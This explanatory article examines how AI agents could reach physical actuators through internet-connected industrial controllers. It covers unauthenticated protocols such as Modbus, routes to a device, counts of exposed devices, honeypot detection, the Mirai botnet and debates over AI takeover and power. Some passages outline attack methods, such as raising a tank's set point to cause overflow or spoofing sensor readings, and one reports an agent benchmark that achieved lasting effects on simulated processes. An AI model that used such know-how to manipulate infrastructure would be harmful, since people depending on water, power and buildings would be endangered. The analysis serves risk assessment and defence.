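# Internet-connected devices and industrial controllers as actuators reachable by AI agents

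## What it means to control a physical device over a network

An actuator is a part that turns a signal into physical action, such as a valve, motor, relay or electric lock. For most of the history of machinery, the signal came from a hand, a lever or a dedicated wire. Today it often comes from a small computer, which often has a network connection. A program that can send messages over a network can therefore, in principle, open a valve or stop a motor many miles away. So can an AI agent, which is a language model that chooses actions one at a time while other software carries them out and returns the results. How much agents could physically do this way depends on the equipment at least as much as on the agent.

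Engineers use the term operational technology (OT) for computers and networks that run physical equipment, to distinguish them from office IT. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts industrial control systems, building automation, transport systems and electronic door access as OT in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Much of it grew out of older machinery, as owners replaced mechanical controls with digital ones and later moved these from specialised wiring to the cheap standard networks that offices use.

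### One pump and one tank

Suppose a town stores drinking water in a tank five metres high and fills it with one electric pump. A sensor in the tank measures the depth and sends the measurement to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. The PLC's stored program starts the pump when the depth falls below two metres and stops it when the depth rises above four. To do this, the PLC sends a signal to a relay, which switches the pump motor. Staff watch the depth on an operator screen, where they can also change the two thresholds, called set points.

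This is a control loop, and it runs without human intervention. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on real controllers, describes the cycle inside the PLC. In each scan, the controller reads the sensor values and stored settings, evaluates its program and sends new commands to the actuators. The water level changes in response, and the controller reads the new level in the next scan. NIST puts the cycle time of such loops at milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process.

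A utility with forty tanks can use a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system to gather readings from all of them in one control centre, instead of posting someone at each tank. In one of NIST's examples, the centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new set points when needed. The PLC on site, not the control centre, usually runs the pump, and it can keep doing so if the link goes down.

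A hand switch lets a worker run the pump without the controller, which is called manual operation. A separate safety system shuts a process down when it leaves safe limits. On the tank, this could be a float switch near the rim that cuts power to the motor regardless of the PLC's commands. Refineries and chemical plants use elaborate safety systems with their own sensors, logic and actuators. Engineers traditionally kept safety systems physically apart from the main controls, though NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate.

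Someone can misuse the pump by changing a single setting, without continuously controlling it remotely. If they raise the upper set point from four metres to six, the PLC will run the pump until the tank overflows, because the tank is only five metres high.

### Commands without a check on the sender

To change that number from a distance, a sender needs a route to the PLC and a message in a format, or protocol, that the PLC accepts. Many older industrial protocols give senders no way to prove their identity. The clearest example is Modbus, which *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), a survey by the security firm Bitsight, calls the most widespread protocol for industrial sensors and actuators. Any machine on the same network can send a Modbus write request, which specifies a memory location and the value to put there.

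The original designers had reasons for leaving out security checks. OT began in isolation, on specialised hardware, so anyone who could send a message was already inside the plant. The processors were small, and NIST notes that many older systems still lack the memory and computing power for encryption or even password protection. In an emergency, a login screen should not delay an operator who has to stop a pump immediately. Owners later connected the equipment to wider networks without changing the protocols.

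Umbelino reviews the main protocols and finds that BACnet, which runs heating, lighting and lifts in buildings, and IEC 104, which grid operators use to control substations and circuit breakers, have the same gap as Modbus. Most North American water and electric utilities that use the DNP3 protocol still run it without authentication. Secure variants exist for almost all of these protocols, but few owners use them.

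For guidance published in February 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA asked owners and operators what motivates them to secure their communications and what stops them, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, quotes CISA as saying that secure versions have been available "for over two decades". CISA also warned that an intruder can impersonate a device or alter a message in transit. An attacker could therefore leave the tank's set points unchanged and keep the pump on by repeatedly sending the PLC a false level reading of one metre.

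A secure form of BACnet already exists, but in practice it needs new network hardware and digital certificates that someone has to issue, renew and replace for as long as the equipment runs. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that fear of downtime also remains a major obstacle to adoption. Some owners compromise by "wrapping" the old traffic. They leave the protocol in place and add a gateway that authenticates messages between parts of the network, but messages beyond the gateway are still unprotected.

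The age of the equipment makes all this slower. NIST gives OT components a life of 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, against three to five for office computers. Umbelino puts the upper end at 20 to 30 years. Controllers are also harder to patch than office laptops. The vendor and the owner both have to test an update first, and the owner has to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead. Sometimes only one vendor can service the system, and it may withdraw support if the owner adds another firm's security software. A town with one working pump can reasonably decide each year to leave it alone, which is how a controller from 2005 can still be on a network in 2026.

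### Four routes to an actuator

Software can arrive at the pump in four ways, and they call for quite different defences.

The most direct route is through an exposed device, one that accepts connections from anywhere on the public internet. This exposure is usually unintended. For example, a contractor may install a modem to fix faults remotely, but the modem also accepts connections from anyone else. Umbelino found around 180,000 internet addresses responding across 15 industrial protocols in 2025. Newer controllers often also run a web server or file transfer service, which may have its own security flaws.

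Intruders can also reach a controller through the company network. Many plants link their control network to it so that managers can see production figures, and the company network connects to the internet. An intruder who takes over an employee's account can try to reach the computers that staff use to operate the plant. NIST recommends firewalls, separate passwords for the two networks, and in some places one-way gateways that only let data out of the control network. If the intruder reaches those computers, sender checks on the controller may not help, because the commands come from a legitimate machine. Stuxnet, the malicious program that hit Siemens controllers, worked this way. Umbelino describes how it replaced a component of the engineers' software and inserted its instructions into their ordinary programming sessions.

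The third route is the vendor's server. Many products, from thermostats to solar inverters, keep a connection open to the manufacturer's online service. The owner's phone app sends a command to the service, which forwards it to the device and can command the rest of the fleet the same way. NIST describes an industrial version in which a middle tier, often in the cloud, receives commands from business software and passes them down to the equipment. A firewall around the pump doesn't block these commands, because the pump's controller opened the connection.

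The last route is permitted access, in which the owner deliberately gives control to a person or an AI system. It requires no break-in or security flaw. Its only limits are the owner's choices about which set points the system may change, within what range, and who can see the changes.

### Six steps from connection to consequence

Reports about hacked infrastructure tend to describe very different achievements in the same words. "Hackers accessed a water system" can mean that someone saw a login page or that a town lost its water. Six steps separate the two, and an attempt to control the pump can fail at any of them.

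1. The device has a network connection. The town's pump may have none. Plenty of pumps run from a float switch and a relay, with no computer anywhere.
2. An outsider can reach it. The PLC may sit on a network that has no path in from outside, or behind a one-way gateway that sends level readings out.
3. It accepts a command. The controller may demand a password or a certificate. On many models a physical key switch, left in the "Run" position, blocks any new program, although it may still allow changes to set points.
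4. The command affects the process. The PLC may store the new value in a memory location that its program never uses. Or the attacker writes "pump on" directly to the output, and the program recalculates that output in the next scan and switches the pump off again.
5. The effect lasts. If the pump raises the level by half a metre an hour, it needs two hours to get from four metres to the rim. In that time an operator may see the alarm and reset the value, a worker may turn the hand switch, or the float switch may cut the power.
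6. The effect matters beyond the site. Water runs into a ditch, the town draws on a second tank, and nobody outside the utility notices.

Outsiders most often miss the fourth step, the process-linked write, which changes a value that the running process uses. Finding the right place to make one takes local knowledge. Zhou and colleagues point out that the same pump command may be a named item on one make of PLC and a numbered register on another. They therefore score an accepted write separately from a process-linked one, and a brief disturbance separately from a lasting one. The agents in their test started with network access and achieved a lasting effect on a simulated process in 75 of 240 runs.

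All six steps have to succeed, so moderate odds at each step make for poor odds overall. If each step worked four times in five, independently, the whole chain would work about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). That estimate is for one attempt on one pump, but software can retry with little effort, and separate sites are often not independent. Umbelino notes that one PLC operating environment, CODESYS, runs on hardware from more than 500 vendors, and that a contractor who misconfigures one site has probably repeated the mistake at others. Anyone who completes the first four steps at one such site may therefore have completed them at hundreds.

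The routes also enter the chain at different points. With an exposed device that uses an old protocol, an intruder can skip the first three steps but not the fourth, because raw memory has no labels. An intruder who enters through the office network has to work to complete the second step, but may then reach an operator screen that shows the pump by name, with a button to control it. Control of a vendor server or permitted access usually completes the first four steps together, because the available commands are the ones meant to run the equipment. Only persistence and scale then remain.

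The sixth step varies most with the kind of site. A tank overflow stays local, but NIST describes how losing one communications network on an electricity grid could take a large generator offline, unbalance the system and cause a wide blackout that also stops refineries, pipelines and water treatment.

### The dispute over capability and power

People disagree about whether any of this gives a capable AI system real leverage. The best-known argument that it need not comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that discussions of AI risk focus on intelligence when what matters is power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". The fear they describe is that growing capability leads to growing power, which leads to loss of control. They accept that capability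 will probably keep growing. They say that people who worry about superintelligence have given up on stopping capability from turning into power, and so rely entirely on giving very powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capability from turning into power.

Their tools for doing so come largely from ordinary engineering: fail-safes that return a system to a safe state, circuit breakers that halt it at a threshold, and "least privilege", the rule that every user or program gets only the access its task requires. The float switch on the tank is a small example. They also expect the market to help, since badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth deploying. They leave military AI out of the analysis. They concede that a misbehaving AI agent in control of almost every consumer device is a difficult case for their view, but they see it mainly as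 a problem of concentrated power. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the thesis that a long causal chain separates what AI can do from its effects on society.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier makes the clearest case for the opposite view, that the leverage is already built. A robot senses, thinks and acts. In *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot*, Schneier (2016) argues that the internet now has sensors for eyes and ears, actuators for hands and feet, and computing for a brain. He concludes that people are building "a world-sized robot" without noticing. In *The World as a Robot* (2023), he adds that large language models have upgraded the thinking part.

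Schneier's comparison of the internet to a robot proves less on its own than it seems to. A real robot has one controller, while the internet's connected devices use dozens of protocols and belong to millions of owners, and Schneier himself says the whole won't have a single mind. Connection is also only the first of six steps. His stronger point is about what he calls class breaks, single flaws that open every system of one type, which mean that each pump may not be a separate problem. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), he rejects the idea that AI threatens human extinction but still thinks catastrophic risk from AI and robotics deserves worry, because these systems act on the world physically and are vulnerable to class breaks.

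Holden Karnofsky raises a similar worry in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. If that would be alarming, he argues, so are large numbers of AI systems without bodies. His argument depends on the AIs' numbers and skill, and would hold even if no PLC were connected to a network.

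A third version involves no break-in. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay that gives its author's views and not those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts that people will willingly hand over control of infrastructure because they benefit from it. It compares two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has staff who study every recommendation, while the other follows them blindly and makes far more money because it can trade far more often. Each new level of performance then becomes the baseline. A hospital that goes from saving 100 lives a week to 200 with AI can't remove the AI without, in effect, killing 100 patients a week. To illustrate the difficulty of switching things off, the essay describes how the US government considered cutting the nation's power for two minutes in tribute when Thomas Edison died in 1931, but settled for a voluntary dimming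 of lights after an outcry.

The trading example applies only partly to water. A town utility has a regulator, and no rival can win its customers by skipping checks. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has a weakness here, because it relies on safeguards that owners could install, and owners of industrial equipment have left secure protocols uninstalled for two decades. They have done so for reasons of cost and uptime that make sense for each site individually. In Narayanan and Kapoor's favour, float switches and hand switches don't require a new protocol, and a great many are already in place.

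The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario forecasts very rapid progress, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes, among other things, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. In November 2025, members of both camps published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. A machine-written abstract of that article lists keeping AI from autonomously controlling critical systems among the measures that prudent governance requires. This measure would restrict permitted access, the only one of the four routes that better passwords and protocols would not help close.

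## Counting industrial controllers on the public internet

Exposed devices are the only one of the four routes to an actuator that outsiders can count. Recent totals from several companies and research groups range from about 68,000 devices to about 180,000 internet addresses. Much of the gap comes from differences in what they count, and none of them counts pumps or valves.

### How a scan works

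Every machine that accepts connections from the internet has a numerical address. The older address system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for one company to try them all. Each address has 65,536 numbered ports, which let a machine run several services, such as a web page on one port and an industrial protocol on another.

Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) describe in *Censys* how their company, also called Censys, scans the internet in two phases. Its servers first send a short packet to an address and port and note whether anything answers. Any program could have answered, so the servers then try a handshake, the opening exchange of a particular protocol. They record a Modbus device only if the reply follows the rules of Modbus. Censys has built about 200 of these handshakes. Every day it checks the usual ports of selected protocols, but it needs nine months to cover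 every port at every address. It rechecks known services at least daily and deletes any that have not answered for 72 hours.

The results go into a searchable database, so someone looking for a controller doesn't have to scan for it. Durumeric and colleagues put 100 decoy servers online in September 2024 and measured how long search engines took to find them. Censys took 12 hours on average, and the older Shodan took 77. A pump exposed by a badly configured modem on Monday morning would therefore probably be in at least one index by Thursday. Censys now withholds industrial results from some of its research users, after finding that malicious actors had used its research programme to look for vulnerable systems.

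Scans miss many devices. They can't find a controller behind a company firewall, or a thermostat that opens its own connection to the vendor's server, so they measure only one of the four routes. They also cover little of IPv6, the newer and vastly larger address system. Censys estimates that it finds 97% of IPv4 services on the hundred busiest ports, but only 62% across all ports. Scans don't exploit flaws or get around passwords, so a completed handshake shows only that an outsider can reach the device, which is the second of the six steps from connection to consequence.

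Operator screens need a different search because many are ordinary web pages or remote desktops that use no industrial protocol. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) describes how scanning companies have begun to sort screenshots with machine learning. Finding control screens in those screenshots previously took manual work or produced many false matches.

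### The current counts

According to Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), an average of about 134,000 hosts (machines at distinct addresses) ran industrial services in early 2026, up from about 129,000 in 2024. The United States had 32% of them, more than 40,000, and Turkey came second with fewer than 10,000. About 70% of the world total were on consumer and mobile networks, a proportion that has barely changed in two and a half years.

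*The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports, from the full edition, that Verizon's cellular network alone carried 10% of the exposed hosts and 27.5% of the exposed operator screens. More than 80% of the hosts also ran an ordinary computing service, such as a web server or remote login, so an intruder may not need to understand the industrial protocol. This probably matters for AI agents too, because much more practice material exists for web servers than for substations.

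Bitsight's survey shows a similar plateau. It found about 180,000 addresses a month in 2025, while Umbelino had expected the figure to pass 200,000. On the 13 protocols that Bitsight had also tracked in 2024, exposure peaked in January 2025 and then stayed around 170,000. Modbus and Niagara Fox, a protocol for managing large buildings, made up around half of the 2025 total.

Rodda and Mavroudis searched Shodan for 15 protocols and found 68,243 devices. In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) used Censys' raw data on 17 protocols. Their totals, which include decoys, were around 140,000 hosts in April 2024 and 150,000 in January 2025.

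| Source | Period | Unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | Early 2026 | Hosts | About 134,000 |
| Umbelino | 2025 | Addresses per month, 15 protocols | About 180,000 |
| Mladenov and colleagues | January 2025 | Hosts, 17 protocols, with decoys | About 150,000 |
| Rodda and Mavroudis | Published 2025 | Shodan results, 15 protocols | 68,243 |

### Why the counts disagree

The counts disagree partly because they use different units. Censys (2024) announced more than 145,000 exposed industrial services, but Censys now puts the number of hosts for that year at 129,000. The number of services is higher because one host can run two or three. SecurityWeek's *ICS Security* reported the 145,000 as "systems", and news reports tend to lose the distinction in this way.

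Counting addresses can also overstate the number of devices, because mobile carriers often give a modem a new address when it reconnects. If a pump station's modem reconnects three times in a month, a monthly count may include that station four times. Umbelino knew this and chose monthly counts because yearly counts would include more duplicates, though a daily snapshot would include fewer.

The protocol lists also differ. Bitsight's includes software that manages backup power supplies for computers. Rodda and Mavroudis include a protocol for ships' navigation instruments, and Mladenov and colleagues include a debugging interface for an operating system used in many kinds of equipment. These are reasonable to track, but few of them control industrial equipment such as valves.

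Counts depend most on how strictly a search confirms that a host is an industrial controller. Mladenov and colleagues found that searching for hosts with the right ports open, without any handshake, returned about 23 times as many results. The extra hosts were unrelated services using the same port numbers, or decoys that accept any connection. In August 2024, Durumeric and colleagues used their own handshakes to test the results of search engines that compete with Censys. Shodan listed 216,000 devices running CODESYS, controller software shared by hundreds of vendors, but only 2,600 passed. Shodan had been matching two common English words that also appear in the replies of hundreds of thousands of web servers. Censys employees ran this comparison and had an interest in the outcome, but their explanation of Shodan's error is specific enough for others to check, and they reported that Shodan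 found slightly more real CODESYS devices than Censys did.

Modbus is the extreme case. In the same test, essentially all of Censys' 42,000 Modbus services passed, compared with 22,600 of the 36,500 listed by Shodan and 27,200 of the 91,500 listed by the Chinese engine Fofa. In 2026, the consumer technology site Comparitech reported 179 exposed Modbus devices, less than a two-hundredth of Censys' figure. Modbus exposure can't have fallen that much, since Umbelino still attributed around half of 180,000 addresses to Modbus and Niagara Fox in 2025. Comparitech almost certainly used a far narrower definition of a device.

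Careful analysis can discard most of the responses in a scan for industrial controllers. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2019), in *Industrial Control Systems*, started with 196,497 responses from three weeks of Shodan data on three protocols in December 2018 and ended with 24,136 devices that they considered legitimate. Only 479 of the discarded responses were honeypots. They removed nearly all the rest through other cleaning, such as deleting bad data.

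### Telling decoys from controllers

A honeypot is a decoy that imitates a real device to record attackers. Honeypots were a negligible share of industrial hosts in 2018, but Mladenov and colleagues classified 15% of industrial hosts as suspected honeypots in April 2024 and about 25% in January 2025. The earlier studies they list found shares between 0.1% and 8%. Some of the rise since those studies must reflect better detection.

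They used three kinds of evidence:

- **Factory settings.** Free honeypot software comes with default details, such as a fictional plant name or a fixed serial number, and many users never change them. Some programs also get small features of the protocol wrong. Either sign makes the host a high-confidence honeypot.
- **Location.** A pump controller belongs at a pumping station. If it appears to be in a commercial data centre, it is probably a program on a rented server.
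- **Number of open ports.** Real controllers offer few services, and 89% of all the hosts had ten open ports or fewer. A host with more than 30 counts as a medium-confidence honeypot. One of the decoys that the team set up as a test had 64,527.

Weaker signs, such as a university network or 11 to 30 open ports, count as low-confidence evidence unless they occur together. A third of the 20,342 suspects in April 2024 were in this group. Excluding the low-confidence suspects lowers the suspected share from 15% to about 10%.

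The method caught both test decoys. Without the factory-settings evidence, the other two signs still caught 99.8% of the known fake fuel-tank gauges and 91% of the known fake Siemens controllers. But the operators of these known fakes had left the default settings in place. A careful operator's decoy on a home broadband connection would probably pass as real. The method also errs in the other direction, since a real controller whose owner routes its traffic through a cloud server would look like a researcher's decoy.

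Williams, Edwards and Gardiner (2024), in *Time-to-Lie*, tried to detect decoys without relying on what a device reports about itself. Every internet packet carries a counter that falls by one at each router, and its starting value depends on the sender's operating system. The Siemens controllers they measured start at 30, 60 or 255, while Linux starts at 64 and Windows at 128. If a supposed Siemens controller sends packets that started at 64, it is probably a Linux server running a decoy.

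The team collected 8,410 supposed Siemens devices from Shodan and got usable readings from 5,141. Their test agreed with Shodan's own honeypot label in 3,176 cases and disagreed in 1,958. Where the test judged a device real but Shodan had labelled it a honeypot, manual checks mostly supported Shodan. The test found 64 clear honeypots that Shodan had missed, but in nearly 1,500 other cases neither label could be confirmed. The errors probably arise partly because the test has to distinguish starting time-to-live values of 60 and 64, and the team estimated the starting value from a count of router hops that can be off by a few. Honeypot operators can also change the value with a single setting. The sample can't be used to estimate the share of devices that are honeypots, because the team deliberately included searches for known ones.

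The share of decoys varies widely by protocol. Based on April 2024 figures from Mladenov and colleagues, it is about 8% for Modbus, 21% for the grid protocol IEC 104, 48% for DNP3, which North American utilities use, and 92% for ProConOS, a little-used controller system. Someone who picks a DNP3 host at random therefore has roughly even odds of reaching a decoy that records the attempt.

Decoys also make claims about trends less reliable. Between April 2024 and January 2025, the raw total rose by about 10,000 hosts, but the total excluding suspected honeypots fell from about 120,000 to about 112,000. The increase of 5,000 hosts that Censys reported over two years is smaller than this uncertainty. In August 2026, Censys (2026) revised its new figures after deciding that some of the hosts were probably not real devices.

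### From a raw count to working equipment

The United States is the best place to try to estimate how many of these hosts plausibly run an industrial process, because Censys' *Research Report* (2024) separated out building controls there.

1. Start with about 40,000 exposed devices. This assumes that one host is one device.
2. Remove building protocols, which leaves about 18,000. This assumes that the protocol reveals the use, which is only roughly true. Modbus, for instance, also runs boilers and electricity meters in offices.
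3. Remove 15% to 25% as honeypots, which leaves 13,500 to 15,300. This assumes that Censys hadn't already removed them and that the worldwide share holds for American industrial devices. The protocol figures of Mladenov and colleagues give some support. In April 2024 the share was about 17% outside the two main building protocols and 13% within them.
4. Remove real equipment that controls nothing, such as test benches, forgotten spares and meters that only report readings. No study cited here measures this. If between half and nine-tenths of the devices do run something, 6,750 to 13,800 remain.

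That gives roughly 7,000 to 14,000 devices, between a sixth and a third of the starting figure. The range is wide mostly because the fourth step is a guess.

The same ratio wouldn't work for the whole world. Building protocols account for more than half of the American devices, but the two main ones make up only about a quarter of the plausibly real listings Mladenov and colleagues found worldwide. Subtracting a quarter from Censys' 134,000 and then applying steps 3 and 4 gives roughly 38,000 to 77,000 devices. The low end is probably too low, since Censys has already removed some of the fakes.

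Durumeric and colleagues confirmed about 20,000 Niagara Fox services and 13,100 BACnet services worldwide in August 2024. Because these are building controls, they belong in any count of reachable actuators but not in a count of industrial ones.

An attacker who needs only one industrial device has tens of thousands of exposed ones to choose from, though that is very few for anyone hoping to control industry as a whole. The exposed devices are also an unusual sample of industrial equipment. Censys describes the typical sites as substations, pump houses, remote wells and unstaffed automation equipment, where a cellular modem may be the only practical connection. A large refinery is more likely to keep its controllers inside a company network, where internet scans would not count them.

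### The missing denominator

The fraction of all controllers that is exposed would be a more useful figure, but nobody knows how many controllers there are. Umbelino notes that such totals rarely exist even for a single country, and that medium and large organisations struggle to list their own equipment. Sales figures wouldn't provide the total either, because controllers stay in service for decades, manufacturers build them into other machines, and no one reports when one is scrapped.

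The fraction therefore depends on how many working controllers we assume exist worldwide. If there were 10 million, the estimate above would put between 0.4% and 0.8% of them on the public internet. If there were 100 million, the share would be between 0.04% and 0.08%.

Umbelino instead divides each country's exposed addresses by its industrial energy use. The United Kingdom has about 2,600 exposed addresses and Portugal about 1,100. On Bitsight's energy figures, that comes to about 3 per terawatt-hour for the United Kingdom and 13 for Portugal, so Portugal looks worse despite having fewer. Lithuania has the highest ratio by a wide margin. Umbelino acknowledges that the measure is crude. One aluminium smelter can use as much power as hundreds of small workshops and have far fewer controllers, so heavy industry makes a country look safer than it is.

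### Owners whom nobody can find

A scanner can find an exposed controller in a few hours, but identifying its owner can be impossible. Public registration records show who holds each internet address. A factory with its own block of addresses may be listed there, but a pump house modem's address is registered to the mobile carrier. Censys points out that the carrier has no role in running the equipment and no authority over its settings. The town that owns the pump may never hear that the controller is exposed, and may not know the modem exists. When attackers struck exposed controllers at US water systems in July 2026, the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that modems put in by installers may be missing from the owner's records and routine scans.

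Mladenov and colleagues tried to warn some owners by email, with mixed results:

- One of the largest energy companies in Northern Europe confirmed that it had exposed a device by accident, and acted on it with the help of the national response team.
- A Dutch internet provider with 246 exposed systems on its network replied that its security team would consider telling the customers.
- Four German industrial plants hadn't answered after 90 days, and their controllers were still online.

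The most successful campaign had government support. In October 2024, Censys found that anyone could change settings on the water systems of 268 US towns and cities through operator screens that required no login. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state officials contacted the utilities, and more than 97% of the screens came off the public internet. This was a favourable case because Censys already knew which towns the screens belonged to and the EPA regulates drinking water. A Modbus reply from an IP address on a mobile network may not show where the device is or which regulator is responsible for it.

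Umbelino proposes that internet providers watch their networks for industrial protocols and pass warnings on, since only they can match an address to a paying customer. The proposal is sensible, and the concentration on Verizon's network suggests that a handful of carriers could do much of this, though it is less clear what they would gain.

### Europe's falling share

Between 2024 and early 2026, Europe's share of exposed hosts fell from 36.5% to 32%, while Asia's rose from 22% to 25%. The world total grew only slightly, so the number of European hosts also fell, from about 47,000 to about 43,000. France, Italy and Belgium together accounted for around 85% of the decline in Europe's share.

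Censys suggests that regulation may be one factor, particularly the European Union's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, but says its data can't establish the cause. The directive covers the whole Union, so it doesn't easily explain the concentration in three countries. Umbelino's figures for 2025 don't fully fit that explanation either. Modbus exposure fell by 42% in Belgium but rose by 56% in the Netherlands and 86% in Portugal, while exposure of the building protocol BACnet rose by 80% in Belgium. Umbelino interprets the Belgian pattern as targeted clean-up alongside growth in building automation.

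Other causes could produce the same numbers. Most exposed hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, so a single carrier could remove thousands of them by putting its customers behind shared addresses, even if no plant owner changed anything. A change in where researchers place their honeypots could also shift the shares. Researchers could test for the carrier effect by checking whether hosts disappeared a whole carrier at a time or one site at a time.

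## Mirai: many devices seized, little physical effect

Botnets show how people use internet-connected devices after taking them over. A botnet is a large group of compromised devices that one operator commands together. The best-documented example, Mirai, took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and home routers in 2016. Its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic and don't appear to have used them to move anything.

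Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) tracked the Mirai botnet from its first day, 1 August 2016, to the end of February 2017. Most of what follows about Mirai comes from their paper, *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*.

### Sixty-two passwords

At first Mirai broke into devices by trying a list of 62 factory-set user name and password pairs, so it didn't need a software flaw. Many manufacturers gave every unit of a product the same pair, and many owners never changed it.

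An infected device contacted internet addresses at random, looking for a remote login service. When one answered, the device tried ten username and password pairs from the list. If a pair worked, the device reported the address and the password to the operators' server. A separate program then logged in, identified the target's processor and installed the matching version of Mirai. The newly infected device also began scanning while it waited for commands.

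Each visit tried 10 of the 62 username-password pairs, so it had only a 16% chance of including any particular pair. But repeat visits took the operators no effort, and after 20 independent visits the chance was about 97%. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device could be infected again through the same password.

Mirai infected 834 devices in its first minute, about 11,000 in its first ten minutes, and 64,500 within 20 hours. Antonakakis and colleagues estimate that early on it doubled about every 75 minutes, more slowly than older computer worms such as Blaster, which doubled every nine minutes. They suggest that the devices' weak processors and slow connections, or the need to guess logins, may have slowed its spread.

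Through September 2016 the botnet had between 200,000 and 300,000 devices, and it peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November. By then someone had published Mirai's source code, and a new version exploited a flaw in the remote-management system that internet providers use to configure customers' routers. Default passwords alone therefore account for roughly half of the peak. The new version also caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom in Germany.

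### How the researchers counted

Mirai scanned addresses blindly, so the team could observe it with a "network telescope", a block of 4.7 million addresses that received little legitimate traffic. Most of what arrived there was scanning or stray data. The team could recognize Mirai's probes because Mirai set a normally random number in each one to the address it was contacting. Chance would have produced about 86 such packets during the study, but the telescope recorded 116.2 billion.

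Those probes came from 55.4 million addresses, about 90 times the number of devices at the peak, because home connections often change address. To avoid counting the same device repeatedly, the team counted only the hosts that were scanning at the start of each hour.

The researchers had more trouble working out what the devices were. They matched the infected addresses to Censys scans made within 20 minutes of Mirai activity, and could identify a type, model or maker from 31.5% of the replies. Cameras and video recorders made up 37% of the replies from encrypted web servers, and routers made up half of those from file transfer services. The researchers concluded that cameras, recorders and routers formed most of the botnet. That is a reasonable reading of the replies they could identify, but more than two-thirds of all the replies remain unidentified.

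### The attack on Dyn

Mirai's operators mainly carried out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a target more traffic than it can handle. In September 2016 they hit journalist Brian Krebs's security blog with 623 gigabits per second of traffic, 35 times the size of the average attack on that site.

The attack with the widest effects hit Dyn on 21 October. Dyn ran part of the domain name system, which converts a website's name into its numerical address. The team recorded 23 attack commands against Dyn in just under six hours. Most of the early attacks lasted about 25 seconds, and floods of one hour and five hours followed. People had trouble reaching Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter, which depended on Dyn to give browsers their addresses.

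About 71% of the 107,000 addresses that attacked Dyn also appeared in the Mirai scans, so other machines may have taken part. Dyn was probably not the main target. Later commands targeted Dyn and Sony's PlayStation network at the same time, and the Dyn addresses under attack handled lookups for PlayStation's domain names. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was trying to disrupt gaming and that the harm to Dyn's other customers was incidental.

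Most of the botnet's other targets were smaller. The team counted 15,194 attacks over five months, and the victims included Minecraft servers, a Russian cooking blog and a mobile phone company in Liberia. The operators also attacked each other. The team grouped Mirai's control servers by the commands they sent and found that Mirai had attacked 26 of the 93 groups.

### Why the cameras' motors didn't matter

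Mirai used cameras as small internet-connected computers. Its operators reached the third of the six steps from connection to consequence, where devices accept their commands, but never tried the fourth, changing a physical process. They still had effects far beyond any one site because they used the devices to send traffic.

Nobody seems to have surveyed how many of the devices could have moved anything, but the passwords Mirai tried give some indication. Antonakakis and colleagues matched 33 entries on the original password list to a maker or a type of device. Nineteen were for network cameras, and most of the rest were for video recorders and routers. Two were for printers, the only products on the list whose main function involves moving parts, and none was for a lock, a thermostat or a pump.

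Some cameras have motors that turn and tilt them. If we guess that cameras made up half of the botnet and that one in five could turn, Mirai controlled about 60,000 motorized cameras at its peak. Some security cameras and recorders also have a relay that an installer can connect to a siren or a door release, but relays wired to a door are presumably much rarer.

These actuators can't do much. Turning a camera away from a gate helps a burglar at that gate and hardly anyone else. Ten thousand cameras can all send traffic to one website, but turning them all away only causes small nuisances in different places. Electrical load is an important exception, because heaters and air conditioners on the same grid draw on a shared supply.

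Using actuators also takes more work than sending traffic, because the command to turn a motor may differ from one model to the next, while an instruction to send traffic to an address means the same thing on every device. Antonakakis and colleagues cite the simplicity of Mirai's behaviour as one reason it could spread across so many kinds of device.

There was also a market for DDoS traffic, whereas few people would probably pay to move a stranger's camera. Many of Mirai's targets resembled those of "booter" services, which carry out DDoS attacks for paying customers.

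So Mirai is better evidence of what botnet operators wanted than of what they could have done. They had enough control of each device to install and run their own programs, and could probably have driven a motor where there was one. An attacker with a different motive might do the extra work this requires. An AI agent that could easily write separate code for each device model would remove some of that work, but routers would still have no motors to control.

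Attack traffic can also have physical effects by cutting equipment off from its network. Of the 5,450 Mirai attacks that specified a port, 3.4% (about 185) used one that often carries the utility protocol DNP3, though a port number alone doesn't prove that the target was a utility. If a flood of traffic reached a pumping station, staff could lose the ability to monitor the pump, but its controller would normally keep it running.

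### Aisuru, Kimwolf and the devices behind home routers

Mirai's successors are several times larger. Cloudflare, a company that filters attack traffic for websites, estimated that a botnet called Aisuru had between one and four million devices in the third quarter of 2025. Its attacks peaked at 29.7 terabits per second. The record rose to 31.4 terabits per second in the fourth quarter, according to Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*. That is about 50 times the size of the attack on Krebs. PC Gamer's *'An unprecedented bombardment'* (2026) reports that Cloudflare attributed the record attack to "Aisuru/Kimwolf".

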